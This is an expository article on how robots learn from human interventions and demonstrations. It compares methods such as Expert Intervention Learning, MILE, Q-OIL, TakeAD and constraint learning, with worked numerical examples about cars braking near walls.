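The Porsche algorithm changes the car's speed only at places where the driver has intervened. A robot that learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any state, also has to work out what to do in states where nobody has corrected it. An intervention suggests that the person found the robot's behaviour just before the takeover unacceptable and preferred the action they took instead. A period without interventions is weaker evidence that the robot's behaviour was good enough.

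Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to teach a robot by example, trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. It works poorly because the robot's small errors take it into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger errors. An algorithm called DAgger fixes this by asking an expert for the right action in every state the robot visits, but this is tedious, and experts give worse answers when they don't feel the consequences. Engineers therefore turned to interventions, where the person acts only when the robot goes wrong.

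### Good, bad and corrected states

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, divide each recorded episode into three groups, which can overlap:

- **Good enough:** what the robot did until shortly before the takeover.
- **Bad:** the last fraction of the robot's behaviour before the takeover. The designer can also include the start of the correction, since the person may take over in a bad state even if they then act well.
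- **Intervention:** everything the person did.

The algorithm learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest cost. Each group sets a condition on Q, where B is a fixed threshold:

Good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B

Bad: Q(s, a) > B

Intervention: Q(s, person's action) < Q(s, any other action)

Training penalises violations of the first two conditions in proportion to how far Q is on the wrong side of B. The algorithm doesn't have to learn exactly how good each action is, so it needs little data. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

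Marking the moments before a takeover as bad allows for the person's reaction time. Suppose a car starts 150 m from a wall at 20 m/s, and the supervisor takes over at 50 m. If the last fifth of the drive before the takeover is marked bad, that covers the stretch from 70 m to 50 m, or one second. If the car starts at 300 m, the same fraction covers 2.5 seconds. The fraction therefore has to shrink as episodes get longer to represent a reaction time.

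This method treats an unnecessary intervention just like a needed one. If the supervisor intervenes at 50 m when the car could have stopped from 25 m, the car still learns that 50 m is too close at that speed. The extra caution may reassure the supervisor, but the engineer can't tell how much of it is unnecessary, because the method does not compute the true safe set.

An earlier method, *HG-DAgger* (2018), trains the robot only on the corrections. Its policy consists of several neural networks that learn from the same data. Their outputs tend to be similar in familiar states and different in unfamiliar ones, so the method uses the difference to measure risk. It learns the risk threshold from the interventions; earlier work had left open where to set it. However, unfamiliar states are not always dangerous, and networks that have learned the same mistake will produce similar outputs.

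Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), learns from both parts of the record, giving corrections a high weight and the robot's behaviour just before them a low one. This raised success by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots compared with earlier methods. The researchers treat interventions as a sign of how much the person trusts the robot. Other evidence makes that doubtful, but the weighting can still help if people step in for another reason, such as impatience.

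People also learn from how the robot responds to their corrections. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that someone who has corrected a robot may assume it won't make the same mistake twice. If the robot updates its policy only after a batch of corrections, the person may not be able to tell which one changed its behaviour.

People can come to trust a robot more when it learns from interventions. Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, tested a robot on household tasks with 48 participants. When the robot used interventions to add to the features it considered, its performance improved, as did people's ratings of trust, workload and usability. Because the robot also performed better, the result doesn't show that fewer interventions alone would raise trust.

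### Comparing the robot with oneself

These methods use the timing of interventions without explaining it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) propose in *MILE* that a person steps in when their own action seems sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do. People have to rely on an expectation because they usually can't see the robot's action before it happens.

Here Q(s, a) is the value of an action, so higher is better. If the person would take action *a*, the probability that they intervene is

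P(intervene | s, a) = Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

The action a′ is what the person expects the robot to do, based on their mental model of it, and E is the average over the actions they think it might take. The constant *c* is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(2) is about 98%. A model that uses Φ this way is a probit model.

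Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the idea with a household robot that moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose going around the jar is worth 2, hitting a glass jar is worth −4, and hitting a plastic jar is worth 1.

| Jar | Chance the person gives the robot of hitting it | Expected value of the robot's action | Effort *c* | Probability of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 50% | −1 | 1 | 98% |
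| Plastic | 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Glass | 10% | 1.4 | 1 | 34% |
| Glass | 50% | −1 | 3 | 50% |

A robot learns most from a person's silence when an intervention was likely. Suppose the robot doesn't know what the jar is made of, but knows that the person thinks it has a 50% chance of hitting the jar and that *c* is 1. The person would stay silent 2.3% of the time if the jar were glass and 69% if it were plastic, so silence multiplies the odds of plastic by 30. But by staying silent, the person approves of what they expected the robot to do, which may differ from what it did.

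The robot doesn't know these values, so MILE removes them from the formula. It assumes that the person chooses among actions with Boltzmann probabilities:

π_h(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when two probabilities are compared:

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The difference in value is therefore a difference between log-probabilities. The full model averages the intervention probability over the actions the person might take, weighted by π_h.

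MILE trains two neural networks together. One learns the person's policy, which becomes the robot's policy, and the other learns the person's mental model of the robot. Half of the training objective rewards correct predictions of when the person intervenes, and uses every moment of the record. The other half rewards correct predictions of what the person does once in control. After training, the robot needs only the policy network.

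### How MILE differs from a safe set

The noisy idealized supervisor also follows a cumulative normal curve, with an intervention probability of Φ((μ − V_S)/σ). That formula depends on whether the best control could still save the machine, whereas MILE's depends on what the person thinks the machine will do. Suppose two cars approach a wall at the same distance and speed, and the supervisor believes only one has detected it. A safe set treats the cars alike, but MILE predicts the supervisor will step in sooner for the car she believes hasn't detected the wall.

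MILE can also represent a driver who speeds up on an empty road because they find the car slow. But its values combine danger with preference, so an engineer can't tell from them which of the two prompted an intervention. The policy it produces has no guarantee of safety, while a safety filter can enforce a safe set. Unlike the Berkeley estimator, MILE doesn't yield a belief about the brakes that an engineer could reuse around a new obstacle.

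Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. With at most 15 episodes of data, it did best or tied for best on every task. In a version with repeated rounds of training, it took no more than ten rounds to match the success rate of the expert that supplied the corrections, and then exceeded it. However, the simulated humans decided when to intervene using MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage over methods that make different assumptions.

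A test with a real person and a robot arm avoids this problem. The robot had to fit an octagonal block through a hole with very little clearance. Its starting policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three episodes each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods improved little.

Finally, ten people supervised the arm, and the researchers tested how well MILE predicted their interventions. It was more accurate than a neural network trained to predict interventions directly. It was also more accurate than always predicting no intervention, which would be right 60–70% of the time because people intervened 30–40% of the time.

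The model assumes that people know what the robot will do, but many supervisory false positives arise because they don't. The second network could in principle learn people's mistaken expectations, but Korkmaz and Bıyık leave the effect of such mistakes to future work. It may also be unclear from the record whether someone who often steps in expects little of the robot or finds intervening easy, and the researchers set *c* by hand for each task. They also acknowledge that MILE uses only the current state, while a person might wait to see whether the robot recovers.

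### When progress stalls

People do seem to take time into account. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded about 200,000 steps of eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every state and action.

The first analysis compared the robot's action with the best available action at each step. The gap was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. But the value of the robot's state had usually levelled off or fallen before the person intervened. All eight participants showed this pattern.

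The difference arises partly because the robot earned a reward only for finishing, so a state's value depends on how many steps remain. If each extra step reduces the value by 1%, a robot that hovers in place loses only 1% per step, which looks like ordinary clumsiness, but after 20 wasted steps the value is 18% below what it could have been.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this finding into a model. The person intervenes with probability α if

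V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

and with probability β otherwise. The window *k* sets how far back the person looks, and δ is the least progress they accept. The researchers chose both values to fit the recorded interventions, then tested the model on data they had set aside. They compared it with a rule used in *RLIF* (2023), under which a person may step in whenever the robot's present action is worse than their own by more than a set amount.

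| Model | Share of predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over time | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Present action only | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model does better, though fewer than one in five of its predictions are correct. Slow progress roughly doubles the chance that a person is intervening, but it doesn't explain most of the timing of interventions.

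The progress model was more useful for choosing between training methods. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the model ranked the methods in the same order as those tests did. There are 720 possible orders, so the match is unlikely to be luck, although some of the methods were variants of one another. The other two models got the order wrong.

These results are good evidence against a rule based only on the robot's present action. They are weaker evidence against MILE, because the researchers did not test its probit formula. The finding would also be consistent with MILE if the person's mental model depended on what the robot had just done. Someone who has watched a gripper hover for two seconds expects it to keep hovering, which lowers the expected value of its next action.

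The evidence against safe sets is weaker still, because a robot arm that stalls on a table wastes time but endangers nobody. Danger can also arise without a stall, as when a car makes steady progress towards a wall until it crashes. According to the study's procedure, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If they were told to do this, the instruction would have encouraged the pattern the researchers found.

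Still, the Berkeley estimator would misjudge a supervisor who pauses to see whether a car reacts. If they watch for one second, they intervene 20 m after the point where they began to worry at 20 m/s, but only 10 m after it at 10 m/s. The estimator infers beliefs about the brakes from how intervention distances change with speed, so it would wrongly attribute part of the delay's effect to those beliefs.

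### When corrections are poor

The recordings also give reason to doubt that the person's action is better than the robot's. Judged by the reference values, the human action was better in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the participant. After an average intervention action, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times after an average action in an ordinary demonstration. In 30% of intervention segments, the robot ended up further from its goal.

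The reference policy is an imperfect standard for judging people's actions, because a task can have several good solutions. A person may guide the gripper to the left side of an object when the policy would move it to the right side. People also had to take over partway through the robot's attempt and steer using only two camera views.

Q-OIL, the training method that came out of this study, therefore treats corrections mainly as hints about what to try. The robot earns a small bonus *b* for each step under human control, along with its reward for the task. This creates a risk. In ordinary reinforcement learning, value spreads backwards to the steps that led to a reward, so the robot could learn to get stuck because rescue pays. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. The one that guides the robot's behaviour learns from the target

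task reward + *b* + γ · Q_task(next state, next action)

where γ discounts the future and Q_task is the second estimate, which ignores bonuses. Each bonus therefore stays with the step that earned it.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL raised success by 10–50% over other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. In a harder test, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the best alternative. The robot succeeded at pouring coffee beans in 70% of attempts with Q-OIL and 30% with the alternative, but with ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance.

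### Real and simulated supervisors in driving

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies an intervention to predicted future states, rather than to earlier ones as Expert Intervention Learning does. While a simulated car learns to drive in traffic, a screen shows its predicted path over the next second, and a person takes over if the path looks dangerous. The algorithm assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the car's at the next few points along that path, and trains the policy to prefer it there, even though the car never reached those points.

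Looking further ahead teaches the car about more dangerous states, but the correction is less likely to suit them. For example, steering left may be correct at first but wrong half a second later. In the driving task, success peaked at four steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds.

The display gives supervisors the information that MILE assumes they have to guess. But the displayed path shows where the car would go if it repeated its present action for the whole second, and the car chooses a new action at every step. At the start of a bend, the path may run off the road even though the car is about to turn. The display could therefore cause false positives, which the algorithm would then learn from.

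Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, trained a driving policy on takeovers by a supervising program instead of a human. The program has access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. It takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision, or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. They first trained the policy to copy the program's corrections, then to favor them over its own actions.

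| Test | Who intervened | Comparison | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, driving | Five students | 46% (best earlier method) | 76% |
| Cai and colleagues, driving | Neural network | 56% (best earlier method) | 80% |
| Cai and colleagues, wiping a table | Neural network | 58% (best earlier method) | 80% |
| Cai and colleagues, fitting a nut | Neural network | 35% (best earlier method) | 51% |
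| TakeAD, driving | Rule-based program | 25% (before learning from takeovers) | 41% |

The students trained the car in only 12 minutes and controlled it for 29% of that time. Expert Intervention Learning had a 1% success rate in the same test. In a different task, it had learned to avoid collisions from a minute of data, but that result evidently doesn't carry over to heavy traffic.

Cai and colleagues tested four earlier methods that let the supervisor decide when to step in. With each method, the students' share of control during training was about 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the neural network that simulated a supervisor. The network took over only when the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. Some of the students' extra interventions may have been false positives, but the students may also have driven more carefully, kept control for longer or corrected the car's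 style.

Simulated supervisors therefore reveal little about perceived safety. TakeAD's program never misjudges a distance or loses patience. It can still intervene needlessly, for instance when the policy starts to pass an obstacle on the left and the program would have passed it on the right, but such interventions don't depend on how dangerous the situation looks. Neither study shows what happens when a car learns from a nervous supervisor.

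### Learning constraints from demonstrations

A robot can also learn what to avoid from demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong. Qadri and colleagues describe Scobee and Sastry's 2019 method as selecting the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose three routes look equally good, but ten demonstrations use only the first two. Forbidding the third route raises the probability of each demonstration from one in three to one in two, which makes the ten together about 58 times as likely.

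The evidence is much weaker if people had little reason to take the missing route. If they would have chosen it only 5% of the time anyway, the record is just 1.7 times as likely with the route forbidden as with it allowed. Similarly, a supervisor's silence is informative only where one would have expected an intervention.

A demonstration shows states the person accepts, and the algorithm has to infer the forbidden ones from gaps. An intervention records a state the person rejected, but only after the robot has reached it. Demonstrators must be able to do the task themselves, while supervisors only have to recognise when it is going wrong. Interventions also depend on what the supervisor believes about the robot, whereas doubts about its software don't affect demonstrations, because the demonstrator controls the machine directly.

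Qadri and colleagues proved that demonstrations reveal the backward reachable tube rather than the obstacle itself. In the proof, the algorithm compares the driver with a free policy, which has the same goal but no constraint, and enough randomness to visit every state. It gives each state the score log(ρ_free / ρ_driver), where ρ_free and ρ_driver are how often the free policy and the driver visit that state. A safe driver never enters the tube, so ρ_driver is zero there and the score is infinite, while the score is finite everywhere else.

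This requires the driver to visit every safe state at least occasionally. In practice, safe states that nobody visited also look forbidden, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their experiment to these gaps. They add that earlier studies often used very agile robots, whose tubes barely extend beyond the obstacles, so the algorithms appeared to have recovered the obstacles themselves.

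### Moving the rule to a car with better brakes

Suppose an engineer learns a constraint from a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and installs it in one that brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the learned tube begins 50 m from the wall, although the new car needs only 25 m to stop. If the new car follows the edge of the old tube, it brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 5 seconds to stop. With its own tube, it would hold its speed for 1.25 seconds and then brake to a stop in 2.5 seconds, so the old constraint adds 1.25 seconds to every approach.

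Applying a constraint learned from a car with better brakes to a car with weaker ones is dangerous. If the weaker car brakes at 4 m/s² and waits until it is 25 m from the wall, as the constraint allows, it hits the wall at 14 m/s. The engineer can prevent this by treating the learned tube as a keep-out set and computing a new tube around it for the weaker car.

In the example Qadri and colleagues give, this second calculation doesn't make the weaker machine overcautious, although they conclude that it can. The weaker car has to brake by 50 m to avoid the wall, and if it does, it never enters the better car's smaller tube, so forbidding that tube adds no further restriction. The same is true whenever the weaker machine's tube contains the stronger one's, as it does here.

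To get the full benefit of better brakes, the engineer has to recover the wall's position from the tube. This is possible for a car, because a stationary car is in the tube only if it has already hit the wall. The edge of the learned region at zero speed therefore marks the wall, if some demonstrations approach it slowly. The method fails for machines that can't stop, such as aeroplanes. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. For cars that differ only in their brakes, this gives the tube of the car with the best brakes, which is still larger than the wall.

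A rule learned from interventions depends on the supervisor's beliefs as well as on the machine. If a company fits better brakes and the supervisor doesn't know, the supervisor will still step in at 50 m. The old rule is now more cautious than the car needs, but it still matches what the supervisor thinks is safe, so relaxing it at once would bring back the false positives. If the company keeps the rule, though, the supervisor will only see the car brake gently from 50 m and have no chance to discover what the new brakes can do. The company could show supervisors a few full stops from 25 m, then collect new interventions before changing the rule.
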